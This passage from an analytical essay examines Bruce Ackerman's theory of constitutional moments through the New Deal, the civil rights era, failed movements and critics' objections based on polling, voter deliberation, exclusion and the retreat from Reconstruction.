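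Roosevelt and Congress replied in 1935 with more durable measures, including the National Labor Relations Act, which protected unions, and the Social Security Act. Ackerman calls the 1936 election the triggering election. It gave voters a chance to reject this programme, and they re-elected Roosevelt over the Republican Alf Landon with about 61 percent of the vote.

In February 1937 Roosevelt asked Congress for the power to appoint an extra justice, up to six, for every sitting justice over seventy who did not retire. Kalman reports that Ackerman calls this court-packing plan an "unconventional threat". In Ackerman's account, the justices then had to choose between defending the old Constitution, at the risk of a formal amendment repudiating the Court's traditional role, and accepting the New Deal's view of active government. At the end of March the Court upheld a minimum-wage law much like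 the one it had struck down the year before, and in April it upheld the National Labor Relations Act. Commentators called the change the "switch in time".

Historians still argue about whether the threat moved the two centrists, since Roberts had cast his vote in the minimum-wage case before Roosevelt announced the plan. Ackerman wants to set aside the justices' private motives and look at what the conflict did for democratic debate. Kalman thinks he ends up siding with the historians who explain the switch by politics. She also says he neglects the consequences of the court-packing plan. It was a political disaster for Roosevelt and helped to halt the push for reform in Congress and the White House for about 25 years from 1938. Congress's refusal to pass the plan suggests that support for the New Deal did not extend to every means of protecting it.

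Roosevelt won again in 1940, and a Court made up largely of his appointees confirmed the new order in two cases. *United States v. Darby* (1941) upheld federal rules on wages and hours, and *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) let Congress regulate the wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals. Ackerman says both decisions became landmarks at once because they came in the consolidation phase, when the argument was over.

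The losing party's behaviour is probably the best evidence that the contest over the New Deal had ended. From 1940 to 1960, the Republicans nominated Wendell Willkie, Thomas Dewey, Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon for president, and all of them accepted its basic premises. A party that wants to win has every reason to attack an unpopular settlement, and the Republicans had twenty years to do so. Eisenhower left the settlement in place after he won.

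No amendment records any of this. Ackerman imagines a foreign lawyer who knows only the written text. The lawyer reads that Americans repealed the ban on alcohol in 1933 and later limited presidents to two terms, and he concludes that the New Deal must have been a revolt against big government. In a blog post, *For the Symposium on Bruce Ackerman, We The People, Volume Three* (2014), Ackerman complains that American lawyers credit the people with the great changes up to the Progressive era of the early 1900s, but not with the change made during the New Deal. He thinks the people made this change too, and that the New Deal was unconstitutional until they did. The New Republic's reviewer prefers the simpler explanation that judges applied old and flexible words to a new economy.

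### The civil rights era

After Reconstruction failed, the Southern states built the system of segregation known as Jim Crow and kept most Black citizens from voting. The Supreme Court accepted segregation in 1896, but in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) it held that segregated public schools violated the Constitution. In *Judicial Popular Constitutionalism*, a review of Ackerman's third volume, Donnelly (2015) notes that political leaders started all three earlier constitutional moments, while judges started this one. Critics doubt that a court can start a constitutional moment under a theory built around mobilised citizens.

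Ackerman argues that *Brown* was only a signal. Very few white schools in the Deep South admitted Black children during the 1950s, and the decision provoked a fierce campaign of resistance. As late as 1959, Herbert Wechsler, a prominent liberal law professor, could question its legal basis in a lecture at Harvard without leaving the professional mainstream. But *Brown* started an argument that spread to workplaces, churches and breakfast tables. Harry Truman had already ordered the desegregation of the armed forces, but Ackerman does not date the signal from his presidency because fear of communism, not civil rights, dominated politics then.

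No party took up the movement's cause. The Democrats were an uneasy alliance of Northern liberals and Southern segregationists, and John Kennedy, who became president in 1961, needed both. He waited until June 1963 to propose a strong civil rights bill, after the country had watched police in Birmingham, Alabama, attack peaceful demonstrators. Martin Luther King, the movement's best-known leader, planned his campaigns partly to produce such scenes. Ackerman describes this strategy as a risky substitute for a movement-party, because television producers could turn to more dramatic subjects whenever they liked.

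Lyndon Johnson became president after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. He was a Texan who wanted to show that he was no ordinary Southern politician, and he refused to weaken the civil rights bill. Its opponents in the Senate tried to block a vote by prolonging debate, in the longest filibuster in the Senate's history. A poll in April 1964 found that 70 percent of Americans favoured the bill. Ending the filibuster took a two-thirds vote, which Johnson won with the help of Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate. On July 2, 1964, Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination in employment and in places such as hotels and restaurants.

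Ackerman treats this Act as the proposal, comparable to the Fourteenth Amendment in 1866, and the presidential election that November as the trigger. Emptywheel instead treats the Act itself as the trigger. The Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, had voted against the Act and argued that Congress could not regulate private businesses in this way without a constitutional amendment. Johnson openly asked for a mandate, telling a crowd in Memphis about a week before the vote that the country had to wipe away "the color line across our opportunity". He won about 61 percent of the popular vote, the same share as Roosevelt in 1936. The Democrats took 295 seats in the House to the Republicans' 140, and 68 in the Senate to 32.

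Ackerman calls the 1964 Civil Rights Act a proposal, even though it was already law, because its standing as a constitutional commitment still depended on the voters. A Goldwater victory would have prevented the later civil rights laws, and even the Act itself might not have survived.

Ackerman uses an idea from the law of evidence to explain the triggering election, which he says shifts the burden of persuasion from the movement to its opponents without ending the contest. Before November 1964 the two sides were roughly balanced, and the movement still had to persuade the country. After its landslide, the defenders of the old order had to win back some part of the national government quickly. If Goldwater's supporters had taken the presidency and Congress by 1970 and repealed the new laws, lawyers would remember 1964 as a "mere blip".

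Ackerman does not give every issue in the 1964 campaign the same weight. Civil rights had been debated for ten years and the candidates disagreed sharply about it, so the election could decide the issue. Johnson had announced his War on Poverty only that January, so his landslide was only a signal for that programme. On foreign policy he had promised to stay within the existing consensus, so his victory changed nothing of constitutional importance there. Whether voters saw these differences is disputed, but under this distinction a winner cannot claim a mandate for everything in his platform.

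The ratification phase began in December 1964, when the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Civil Rights Act. The justices relied on Congress's power over interstate commerce, which the New Deal had enlarged. This was a cautious choice. The Court had struck down a similar law under the Fourteenth Amendment in 1883, and its records show that an opinion overruling that decision would have drawn at least one strong dissent. In one of the 1964 cases, about a family restaurant in Alabama, the Court emphasized the $69,683 worth of meat the restaurant had bought from a supplier who got it from out of state. Ackerman finds this a comically small reason for so large a change and thinks the real principles are in the statute and in the speeches of King and Johnson.

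The Court's support saved the movement time. Ackerman imagines that if the justices had followed the 1883 decision, Johnson would have had to use his political strength to fight the Court, as Roosevelt had, while riots in Northern cities weakened King's hold on the movement. He doubts that three-quarters of the states would then have ratified an amendment. So the process went further here because the preservationist institution gave way early. This is in slight tension with his praise for the Court's resistance in 1935, though he can reply that Southern senators and Goldwater's campaign had already put up plenty of resistance.

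King's campaign at Selma, Alabama, forced voting rights to the top of Johnson's agenda, and Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965. It passed the Fair Housing Act in 1968. When the Court upheld the Voting Rights Act in 1966, it let Congress go beyond the justices' own reading of equal protection, which had allowed literacy tests for voters only seven years earlier. Donnelly describes this as the period when the Warren Court, led by Chief Justice Earl Warren, turned the voters' new understanding of equality into legal doctrine.

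The election of 1968 gave opponents another chance. George Wallace, a segregationist former governor of Alabama, ran as a third candidate. Even without winning, he could have denied the others a majority of electoral votes and traded his support for a retreat on civil rights. His support peaked at 21 percent in the polls and fell to 13.5 percent on election day. Richard Nixon, the Republican winner, opposed busing children to integrate schools, but he expressly supported the civil rights statutes. Ackerman holds that Nixon's victory completed the ratification.

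The civil rights movement won its final vote in 1968 through a Republican victory, four years after the party had nominated Goldwater. This result is stronger evidence of popular acceptance than another Democratic win would have been, because more than eight voters in ten chose a candidate who accepted the new laws, whatever else was on their minds, and party loyalty cannot easily explain agreement across both major parties.

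Consolidation followed under Nixon, who did not make civil rights a priority. When the Voting Rights Act came up for renewal after five years, his administration could have let it lapse, but it supported renewing the Act and extending it to the whole country. Between 1964 and 1969, the share of voting-age Black Southerners who were registered rose from 35.5 to 64.8 percent, and in Mississippi it rose from 6.7 to 66.5 percent. The administration also pushed affirmative action in employment further than Kennedy or Johnson had. In Ackerman's judgment, the change was irreversible in practice by 1972. The statutes of the 1960s had a quicker effect than the Fourteenth Amendment had in the Grant years, despite the amendment's more impressive legal form.

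Ackerman admits that luck played a large part. If the Republicans had nominated a moderate in 1964, voters would have had no clear choice. Dirksen had to help when he did, and Nixon had to resist competing for Wallace's voters. The process depended so much on which politicians happened to be in place that it could easily have failed to register a judgment the public had reached.

### The attempts that failed

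Ackerman counts eight cycles of popular mobilisation since 1776, the latest of which was unfinished when he lectured in 2006. Not all of them succeeded, and the test would be useless if every movement passed it.

Ackerman's clearest example of a failed movement is Populism, a revolt of indebted farmers and their allies against the railroads and banks. The Populists backed the Democrat William Jennings Bryan for president in 1896, but he lost to William McKinley that year and again in 1900. Ackerman describes them as the first great protest movement since 1776 that failed to reach the heights of government. Between 1913 and 1920 the country adopted four formal amendments, which allowed a national income tax, let voters elect senators directly, banned alcohol and guaranteed women the vote. These changes were important but had no strong common direction. Franklin Roosevelt later took up the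 Populists' campaign against concentrated wealth and won, so a movement that fails the test can evidently come back a generation later.

The War on Poverty did not get as far. Johnson's landslide had put it on the agenda, but Hubert Humphrey lost to Nixon in 1968 and George McGovern lost far more heavily in 1972. Ackerman concludes that Americans were not prepared to endorse a constitutional attack on economic inequality. Many of Johnson's antipoverty programmes survived as ordinary law, so the government succeeded in normal politics without changing the fundamental law.

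These two cases are easy to judge because the reformers lost the presidency. Ronald Reagan, who won it twice, is a better test of how strict the theory is. His election in 1980 signalled a challenge to the basic premises of the New Deal and the civil rights era, and in 1984 he carried forty-nine of the fifty states. A monist would readily find a mandate in those results. But Ackerman requires a movement to win sustained control of all three branches, and Reagan's Republicans never won the House of Representatives. In 1987, after they had also lost the Senate, Reagan nominated Robert Bork to the Supreme Court. Bork was a leading critic of the Court's decisions on privacy and abortion, and his appointment might have started to turn the movement's principles into constitutional law. The Senate rejected him 58 to 42.

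A defeat of this kind does not have to be final. In 2006 Ackerman thought the same movement was still trying to change the Constitution by placing sympathetic judges on the Court. He saw its main target as *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that protected abortion, which the Court overruled in 2022. Under Ackerman's theory, a change in the Court's membership could not by itself make the overruling a decision of the people.

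The table shows all seven attempts. Ackerman himself assigned the civil rights events to the five phases. This report applies the same phases to the other cases, and the line between ratifying and consolidating is partly a matter of judgment. The years run from the signal to the last event listed and leave out earlier agitation, which in some cases lasted for decades. The Founding took less than the usual decade or more, partly because it did not have to wait for a series of national elections.

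| Case | Signaling | Proposing | Triggering | Ratifying | Consolidating | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | Annapolis meeting, 1786; Congress's call, 1787 | Philadelphia Convention, 1787 | States agree to call conventions, 1787–88 | Ninth state ratifies, June 1788 | Last two states join, 1789–90 | About 4 |
| Reconstruction | Lincoln's election, 1860 | Fourteenth Amendment, June 1866 | Congressional elections, 1866 | Forced Southern ratification, 1867–68 | Grant's election, 1868; Fifteenth Amendment, 1870; enforcement then fails | About 10 |
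| New Deal | Roosevelt's election, 1932 | Statutes of 1933 and 1935 | Presidential election, 1936 | Court's switch, 1937; election of 1940 | *Darby*, 1941; *Wickard*, 1942; Republican acceptance | About 10 |
| Civil rights | *Brown*, 1954 | Civil Rights Act, July 1964 | Presidential election, 1964 | Court rulings and further statutes, 1964–68; Nixon's election, 1968 | Nixon administration, to 1972 | About 18 |
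| Populists | Bryan's campaign, 1896 | Bryan's platform, 1896 | Failed: elections lost in 1896 and 1900 | Not reached | Not reached | About 4 |
| War on Poverty | Johnson's landslide, 1964 | Failed: no constitutional programme carried through; elections lost in 1968 and 1972 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | About 8 |
| Reagan era | Reagan's election, 1980 | Attempted through judicial appointments; Senate rejects Bork, 1987 | Failed: no sustained control of all three branches | Not reached | Not reached | About 7 |

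## Did the voters in those cases deliberate, and on the question Ackerman says they settled?

The election results show that the successful movements kept winning, but they don't show what voters thought they were deciding. Ackerman needs voters to have paid unusual attention to the constitutional question itself. A farmer who thought hard about crop prices in 1936 but never about the powers of Congress did not reach a considered judgment about those powers. In *For the Symposium on Bruce Ackerman, We The People, Volume Three*, Ackerman says one of his critics' two main themes is that the New Deal and the civil rights laws did not rest on "self-conscious acts of popular sovereignty".

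The objection is most serious for the New Deal because it produced no amendment for voters to read. The historian William Leuchtenburg's *When the People Spoke, What Did They Say?* collects other scholars' complaints. Kent Greenawalt doubted that New Deal activists thought they were amending the Constitution by a new method. Larry Kramer objected that the public "was never asked to adopt the broad principles" that later defined the new order.

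### Klarman's charges

Klarman (1992), in *Constitutional Fact/Constitutional Fiction*, his review of *Foundations*, disputes Ackerman's claim that the 1936 election gave Roosevelt a mandate against the Supreme Court. He thinks the biggest problem may be that Roosevelt "scarcely mentioned the Court" during the campaign. A candidate's victory is weak evidence of voters' views on a question he barely raised.

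Klarman also argues that any mandate may have been narrower than Ackerman needs. The justices had struck down some New Deal laws by close votes and others unanimously, and he says even many liberals thought the laws in the unanimous cases were ill-advised and poorly drafted. Voters could have wanted the Court to reverse only its close decisions.

Leuchtenburg corrects Ackerman on the unanimous rulings, pointing out that the Court unanimously struck down only one important New Deal law, the National Industrial Recovery Act. A farm bankruptcy law that the Court rejected on the same day was the work of two North Dakota Republicans, and Roosevelt had signed it reluctantly.

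Klarman's main point still holds after the correction, because the Recovery Act was the centrepiece of the early New Deal and the public was divided over it. The legal historian Barry Cushman (2002), in *Mr. Dooley and Mr. Gallup*, reports that a week before the Court's decision, 62 percent of people polled opposed the agency that ran the programme. A few days after the 1936 election, 49 percent wanted Congress to create a second version and 47 percent did not. Roosevelt had just won by a landslide, so many of his voters must have opposed reviving his best-known programme or been unsure about it.

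### What voters heard in 1936

Roosevelt had attacked the Court openly in 1935, soon after the Recovery Act decision. He told reporters that the justices had taken the country back to a "horse-and-buggy definition of interstate commerce" and that the question of federal power might take five or ten years to settle. Newspapers reacted so angrily that he avoided the subject for a year, even when the Court struck down his farm programme. Leuchtenburg explains that Roosevelt did not want to give the Republicans a cause, knew that many Americans disliked tampering with the Court, and had not yet chosen a plan.

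Klarman was, if anything, too generous to Ackerman about the 1936 campaign. The Democratic platform was deliberately vague, promising a "clarifying amendment" only if ordinary legislation could not solve the country's problems within the existing Constitution. Roosevelt did not mention the Court once during the campaign.

But voters could hardly have missed the issue, because Roosevelt's opponents raised it constantly. The Republican platform promised to resist "all attempts to impair the authority of the Supreme Court". Former president Herbert Hoover asked the party's convention whether it had any assurance that a re-elected Roosevelt would not get to choose new justices, and the delegates shouted "No". William Randolph Hearst's newspapers ran a front-page editorial predicting that Roosevelt would change the Constitution and pack the Court. Alf Landon, the Republican candidate, asked a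 crowd at Madison Square Garden whether Roosevelt would submit an amendment to the people or get around the Constitution "by tampering with the Supreme Court", and the crowd joined in his refrain, "The answer is: no one can be sure."

The Court's critics were just as vocal. After the Court ruled against the farm programme, police near Iowa State College cut down effigies of the six justices in the majority. Members of Congress introduced more than a hundred measures to curb the Court in 1936. When the Court struck down New York's minimum-wage law for women that June, only ten of 344 newspaper editorials in one sample approved. Leuchtenburg concludes that Ackerman exaggerates when he pictures Americans going to the polls with these questions "ringing in their ears", but that he is much closer to the truth than his critics allow.

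The evidence that the public paid attention is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that voters were considering a definite measure is poor, at least as far as the Court was concerned. Writers could still dismiss the Republican warnings as nonsense. Just before the election, Frederick Lewis Allen assured readers of *Harper's* that enlarging the Court was unlikely because it would be "too obviously a cowardly move". Roosevelt announced exactly that plan three months later. In one of two conflicting accounts of his strategy, Landon said he had hoped to force Roosevelt either to reveal his intentions or to keep quiet and lose any claim to a mandate. That reasoning is hard to fault, and it implies that Roosevelt had no mandate for court-packing.

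Ackerman can reply that the proposal before the voters was the 1935 legislation, and that court-packing was only a threat made later to protect it. This is his best answer to Klarman, since Congress had passed those laws and anybody could read them.

The reply works better for minimum wages than for federal power over industry and agriculture. The Republicans had also rejected the minimum-wage decision, and their platform said that states could pass such laws under the Constitution as it stood. When the Court reversed itself on minimum wages in March 1937, it adopted a position that both parties had taken to the voters, but the parties disagreed about federal power.

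### What the pollsters asked

George Gallup and Elmo Roper began publishing a new kind of opinion survey in 1935, based on small samples chosen to resemble the whole electorate. Ackerman cannot easily dismiss such evidence, because he cites some of Gallup's figures himself and says that Gregory Caldeira's 1987 statistical study of opinion on the court-packing plan "should be required reading".

In April 1936, Roper asked people to choose between two descriptions of the Court's recent conduct. 39 percent said it had "protected the people against rash legislation", and 22 percent said it had "stood in the way of the people's will". Most of the rest had no opinion, and people with no opinion outnumbered the Court's critics. So seven months before the election that was supposed to settle the matter, most people did not think the Court was defying them. Opinion may have moved by November, because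 the Court issued its unpopular minimum-wage ruling a few weeks after the poll.

Gallup also asked about amending the Constitution. Cushman gives the wording of three of these questions, and the table shows the answers of people who expressed an opinion.

| Date of poll | Amendment that Gallup described | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1936 | "transferring to the Federal Government the power to regulate agriculture and industry" | 43% | 57% |
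| December 1936 | "giving Congress the power to regulate agriculture, commerce, industry, and labor" | 45% | 55% |
| March 1937 | "giving Congress greater power to regulate industry and agriculture" | 58% | 42% |

The December poll is the most damaging to Ackerman. Six weeks after Roosevelt's landslide, most people with an opinion opposed adding to the Constitution a power very like the one the Court would accept in the early 1940s. The March result looks better for him, but Gallup had changed the question, and people could now say yes even if they wanted Congress to have only a little more power. The poll also came during the fight over court-packing, and Cushman suggests that some people may have supported an amendment as an alternative to Roosevelt's plan, which he says never had majority support in the polls.

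Cushman adds that even 58 percent falls short of the large majority people usually associate with changing a constitution. Ackerman does not accept that standard, which comes from Article V, because he thinks a slim majority can be decisive if it keeps winning. But opposition from 55 percent is a problem under any standard.

Answers to other poll questions, reported by Leuchtenburg, suggest that Roosevelt's supporters did connect their vote with the Court. In one survey, 84 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans favoured an amendment to allow minimum-wage laws. Around the time of the election, pollsters asked whether the Court should be "more liberal in reviewing New Deal measures". Democrats said yes by 80 percent to 20, and Republicans said no by 78 to 22.

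The voters apparently wanted the justices to read the existing Constitution more generously. They could consistently want this and also oppose an amendment, if they thought the Constitution already allowed the New Deal and the justices had misread it. But then they were asking for better judging, whereas Ackerman believes they made new fundamental law. Many of Roosevelt's voters would probably have rejected Ackerman's argument that the New Deal was unconstitutional until the people changed the Constitution.

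Gallup's polls before the 1936 election may have understated support for giving Congress more power. His election forecast fell 6.9 points short of Roosevelt's share of the vote, partly because he had interviewed too few poor people, among whom Roosevelt was popular. He improved his methods afterwards, so the same error is less likely to explain the December result.

### More deliberation than usual

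Ackerman can still appeal to his comparative standard, which requires only more deliberation than usual. Gallup's mistake is some evidence in his favour. Gallup had based his quotas on turnout in rich and poor districts at earlier elections. "But in 1936 the poor were aroused," he explained, and they voted in much greater numbers than before. He also blamed a late swing to Roosevelt, so the size of the error is only a rough guide to how many new voters appeared. Still, many people who usually didn't vote evidently thought this election was worth their time.

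The evidence that voters studied the issues is weaker than the evidence that they turned out to vote. The National Labor Relations Act (the Wagner Act) was one of the most disputed new laws, and Gallup asked several times whether Congress should revise it, repeal it or leave it alone. In April 1938, a year after the Court upheld it, 56 percent of respondents either did not know the law or had no opinion. That summer, only 34 percent had an opinion about the board that enforced it. Gallup took these polls after the period of greatest excitement, but strikes and a famous court case had kept labour law in the news.

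Ackerman could reply that people knew less about such things in the 1920s. He may be right, but nobody can measure the difference, because scientific polling began only in 1935. The comparative standard is reasonable in principle, but no one can fully apply it to the New Deal or anything earlier. It works best against critics who expect ordinary voters to discuss issues as carefully as people in a seminar. It does not help Ackerman much if people were unusually excited about Roosevelt but knew no more than usual about his laws.

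They may also have been grateful for the economic recovery. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels have argued that Americans supported the New Deal only because it seemed to work, in which case voters in 1936 were judging recent results. Blake (2020), in *The New Deal*, tests this explanation against early Gallup polls and finds little evidence for it. This helps Ackerman, since people who support policies for reasons other than their own recent fortunes have at least formed a political opinion, though not necessarily one about the Constitution.

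### One vote on many questions

Even an attentive voter in 1936 had only one vote for president. She might have liked Social Security, disliked the farm programme, trusted Roosevelt personally and worried about what he would do to the Court. Critics call this the bundling problem, and it affects every attempt to infer a mandate from an election of candidates. Cushman traces the point to James Bryce, a British observer of American politics who called choosing people for office an "indirect and often unsatisfactory" way to express views on policy. Gallup liked to illustrate the problem with a presidential candidate's sign from the musical *Of Thee I Sing*, "A Vote for Wintergreen Is a Vote for Wintergreen," which names the candidate but no policy.

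A party's seat count can make support for its programme look even stronger than its vote does. After the 1936 election, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by nearly five to one in the Senate and by three to one in the House. Gallup estimated that voters had preferred Democrats by only about three to two.

Levinson, in *Popular Sovereignty and the United States Constitution*, quotes Ackerman's reply that the American system tests a movement through a series of elections, a "rigorous institutional obstacle course" in which opponents get repeated chances to win. Ackerman says the objection wrongly supposes that the system tries to isolate single issues for the voters. He also distrusts the single referendum that critics often prefer. In states such as California, he says, voters decide on long lists of unfamiliar proposals after a burst of advertising, and he calls such votes "charades".

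Repeated election victories are a good answer to the worry that one result was a fluke, but a weaker answer to bundling, because each election can present voters with much the same package. Roosevelt was the Democratic candidate in 1932, 1936 and 1940. A voter who admired him but had no view on federal power could vote for him all three times, and the third vote would be no better evidence of opinion on federal power than the first.

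Repeated elections begin to show what voters think of each issue only when candidates offer different combinations of positions, as they did once Republican candidates accepted the New Deal. Voters could then reject the movement's leader without rejecting the New Deal. The Republicans' acceptance is therefore better evidence than Roosevelt's own victories, but only of what the public had come to accept by the 1940s and 1950s, not of what voters meant in 1936.

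Surveys from the end of the decade fit this reading. Few people wanted to take the New Deal much further or to reverse it. In November 1939, *Fortune* magazine, which published Roper's polls, asked people to choose among several descriptions of the New Deal. About 45 percent, the largest share, said it had "done a lot of good" and should continue with some improvements. About 16 percent said it had been bad for the country and would take years to clean up. In October 1940, nearly 63 percent of those with an opinion wanted the next administration to continue most New Deal measures.

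Leuchtenburg takes a similar middle position on the 1936 election. He thinks Ackerman goes much too far in claiming that voters consciously amended the Constitution, but he agrees that they supported a change in the country's philosophy of government and gave the welfare state "a ringing endorsement". This seems about right, and it supports the claim that Americans deliberately chose a more active government. It doesn't show that they settled what that government's constitutional limits should be.

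Ackerman's plan for two referendums would also address bundling by giving each voter a separate question to answer. There would be less need for this if the obstacle course already showed what voters thought about a particular measure.

### Who was allowed to decide

In 1787 and 1788, enslaved people and nearly all women could not vote for delegates to the ratifying conventions, and many states also required voters to own property or pay taxes. In the congressional elections of 1866, women still could not vote, and most Northern states still barred Black men from voting. The Southern states that had seceded had almost no seats in Congress, although the Fourteenth Amendment would change their law more than any other state's.

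This objection is partly about fairness, but it also weakens the claim that the decision was considered. The Constitution of 1787 protected the slave trade for twenty years and required free states to return people who escaped slavery. Those who would suffer most from these clauses could not vote against delegates who accepted them, so even a long and serious debate could leave out the people with the strongest reasons to object.

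The comparative defence fails here, because voters who pay more attention still cannot speak for people who have no vote. A more promising reply is that later movements have expanded who counts as part of "the people". Levinson describes democratic inclusion as a leading theme of Ackerman's history, and the Fourteenth Amendment and the Voting Rights Act both fit it. This may explain why Americans today can regard the Constitution as theirs, but it does not show that the ratifiers of 1788 expressed the judgment of everyone they claimed to bind. Ackerman would do better to limit his claim to the electorate of the time.

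The South did take part in ratifying the Fourteenth Amendment, but mostly under military rule. Sandalow calls its consent "purely formal" because Congress had left the states no room for the independent judgment that Article V assumes. He credits Ackerman with drawing attention to this problem.

Levinson notes that in late 1865, Congress refused to seat representatives sent by Southern governments that President Johnson had recognised. Yet officials had counted those same governments towards the three-quarters of states needed to ratify the Thirteenth Amendment.

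If the Southern ratifications count for little, Ackerman has to rely on the elections of 1866 and 1868. Those elections are good evidence of what Northern voters wanted, but they don't show that the American people as a whole made the decision, which is what he claims.

Coercion also makes later acceptance hard to interpret. Opponents who give up when they are free to resist provide evidence that the argument is over, but those who give up when soldiers are present may only have found resistance too risky. White Southern officials went back to denying Black citizens their rights once federal enforcement weakened, which suggests that few of them had been persuaded.

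### Popular sovereignty as "make-believe"

Levinson raises a more general doubt, borrowed from the historian Edmund Morgan, about whether "the people" can decide anything. Morgan wrote that government "requires make-believe". For centuries, kings said that God had authorised them. When people stopped accepting this, rulers began to say that the people had authorised them, and Morgan thought this new fiction also helped the few to govern the many. Levinson notes that defenders of very different regimes can use it. A monarchist may say that the people authorised the king, and a Leninist may say that the party knows what the people would want if they understood their own interests.

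The American framers fit awkwardly into a theory of popular decision. In *Federalist 63*, Madison praised the new system for the "total exclusion of the people, in their collective capacity" from government. Hamilton told the Philadelphia Convention that the people "seldom judge or determine right". Under the Constitution they wrote, ordinary Americans elect representatives and never vote directly on a national law or amendment.

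Levinson thinks Ackerman's history follows the same pattern, because it is mostly about leaders. The volume on civil rights quotes Johnson, Dirksen and other senators at length but keeps the movement in the streets in the background. William Forbath, quoted by Cushman, makes the same criticism more harshly, writing that for Ackerman "the popular will was whatever elites said it was".

This criticism is partly about how Ackerman tells the story, and the material he leaves out would support his case. During the 1963 protests in Birmingham, police jailed between three and four thousand children, including a nine-year-old girl. Levinson argues that the children's willingness to risk their lives led Kennedy to support the movement openly. Accepting such risks shows seriousness more clearly than any senator's speech could. But this is evidence about the people who marched, and we know less about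 what the millions who watched on television thought the Constitution required.

Morgan is right at least that nobody can observe the will of the people directly and then check whether an election measured it accurately. Every claim about it depends on some procedure for collecting and counting individual opinions, and a different procedure may give a different result. Levinson is committed to popular sovereignty, so he does not conclude that the idea is worthless.

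Some procedures also limit what leaders can say in the people's name more than others do. Roosevelt's opponents could run against him, and Congress refused his court-packing plan. A Leninist party that claims to speak for the people's true interests allows neither kind of opposition. The series of obstacles Ackerman describes therefore provides evidence of popular support, because the movement's leaders might have lost, but it cannot show that the nation shared a single view.

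### Does a crisis improve judgment?

Each of Ackerman's early cases came out of an emergency, or what its leaders called one. This may help explain why people paid attention, but fear can also make people think badly.

Thomas Jefferson had suggested that two of the three branches of government should be able to call a convention whenever they thought the constitution needed changing or another branch had broken it. In *Federalist 49*, published in February 1788, Madison opposed frequent appeals to the people because he feared that "the passions, therefore, not the reason, of the public would sit in judgment".

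In Federalist No. 49, Madison had to explain why Americans had recently written so many state constitutions without disaster. His answer was that they had done so during the Revolution, amid "a danger which repressed the passions most unfriendly to order and concord". People had trusted their patriotic leaders, resented the old government, and had no party quarrels over the changes. He did not expect such conditions to return often, and he called constitutional experiments "of too ticklish a nature to be unnecessarily multiplied".

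On Madison's account, danger can make people cooperate, but he also said that confidence in the leaders had "stifled the ordinary diversity of opinions on great national questions". This helps a new government survive its first year, but it is a serious drawback for Ackerman, because his third stage depends on an organised opposition and a public that has heard it. The conditions that made agreement easy in 1776 would make that agreement poor evidence of deliberation.

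Ackerman's cases do not look much like Madison's description. The delegates of 1787 spoke of emergency, but Levinson points out that nobody could accuse the Articles of Confederation of tyranny, and the delegates' opponents argued back vigorously. The voters of 1866 had just lived through a civil war, which is hardly a shared danger because each side threatens the other. The Depression threatened nearly everyone, but it did not repress hostile passions either. The 1936 vote divided sharply by class. When Roosevelt drove through Pittsburgh, crowds stood five and six deep in the poor districts, while in the rich districts the houses were dark and only the servants came out to cheer. More than 60 percent of newspapers opposed his re-election.

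These divisions support Ackerman's argument because the losing side still spoke up during the crises he studied. But they also mean that voters decided in anger or gratitude more often than with the calm that considered judgment suggests.

Ackerman again answers that the process takes time, and that a decade should be long enough for a panic to pass. This is persuasive for a sudden shock but less so for a long emergency. The economy was improving by 1936, but the Depression was not over. By the 1940 election, Germany had conquered France, so voters who wanted an experienced leader in wartime had a new reason to choose Roosevelt.

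The civil rights era is the best case for Ackerman here. The country was prosperous, and most voters in 1964 faced no personal emergency that the Civil Rights Act would relieve. The violence in Birmingham had shocked them the year before, and their sympathy could easily have faded. But the public still accepted the civil rights laws in the 1968 election, which is hard to explain as a reaction to pictures they had seen five years earlier.

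## Can the stages tell genuine constitutional change from false or unjust change?

Ackerman built the stages from the Founding, Reconstruction and the New Deal, so those cases would be expected to fit them reasonably well. A harder test is to use the stages to classify events from other periods. Critics have looked for both false positives and false negatives since *Foundations* appeared, and their most awkward example comes directly after one of Ackerman's own moments.

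### The retreat from Reconstruction

The constitutional scholar Michael McConnell (1994), in *The Forgotten Constitutional Moment*, argued that the retreat from Reconstruction also meets Ackerman's criteria. Reconstruction had promised Black Southerners equal protection and given Black men the vote. Within a generation white Southerners had taken most of this back, and the national government had let them. It is uncomfortably easy to fit these events into the stages:

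1. In 1874 the Democrats won the House of Representatives for the first time since before the Civil War. In the South they were retaking one state government after another, a process they called Redemption.
2. They had a demand that any voter could understand, which was that Washington should stop interfering in the South.
3. In the presidential election of 1876 the Democrat Samuel Tilden won a majority of the popular vote. The Republican Rutherford Hayes won the disputed electoral count, but he soon withdrew the federal troops who were protecting the last Republican governments in the South.
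4. The Supreme Court threw out prosecutions under the voting-rights laws in the 1870s, struck down the Civil Rights Act of 1875 in 1883, and accepted segregation in 1896. Congress repealed most of the voting-rights laws in 1894.

Former opponents also acquiesced. The Republicans' acceptance of the New Deal was good evidence that the argument over it had ended. By that standard, the argument over Black voting rights also ended, because the Republicans gave up enforcing them in the 1890s and neither party seriously took them up again for decades.

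Under dualism, judges are supposed to preserve the people's latest considered decision. If the retreat was a constitutional moment, the justices who accepted segregation in 1896 would have been doing their job, and those who condemned it in 1954 would have been defying the people. Ackerman can avoid this troubling conclusion only by showing that the retreat failed one of his existing tests or by adding a new one.

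Larry Kramer (1996), in *What's a Constitution for Anyway*, noted that Ackerman had not yet directly addressed the rival cases, and inferred that Ackerman thought the public was less deeply engaged in them than in his own three. Ackerman later described a public exhausted by Reconstruction, which fits this view, since people who have stopped paying attention have returned to normal politics and made no constitutional decision. The argument has some merit because Liberty Fund lists an economic depression among Hayes's burdens in 1876, so a vote for Tilden may have had little to do with the South. But Ackerman can't rely on this heavily, because Roosevelt's voters were also concerned about a depression.

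The standard he applied to Reagan works better. The Democrats lost the presidency in 1876 and did not control the White House and both houses of Congress at the same time until 1893. Until then, Republican administrations kept trying to enforce the voting laws. The retreat therefore took about twenty years, twice as long as Ackerman allowed at the time.

His best reply is that opponents of the retreat never had the fair opportunity to organise that *Foundations* had already required. Liberty Fund describes how physical intimidation and economic pressure kept Black voters from the polls and forced white Southerners out of the Republican Party. The historians Downs and Masur (2023) call the campaigns against biracial government "terroristic", and trace Jim Crow to them and to the disfranchisement movement of the 1890s.

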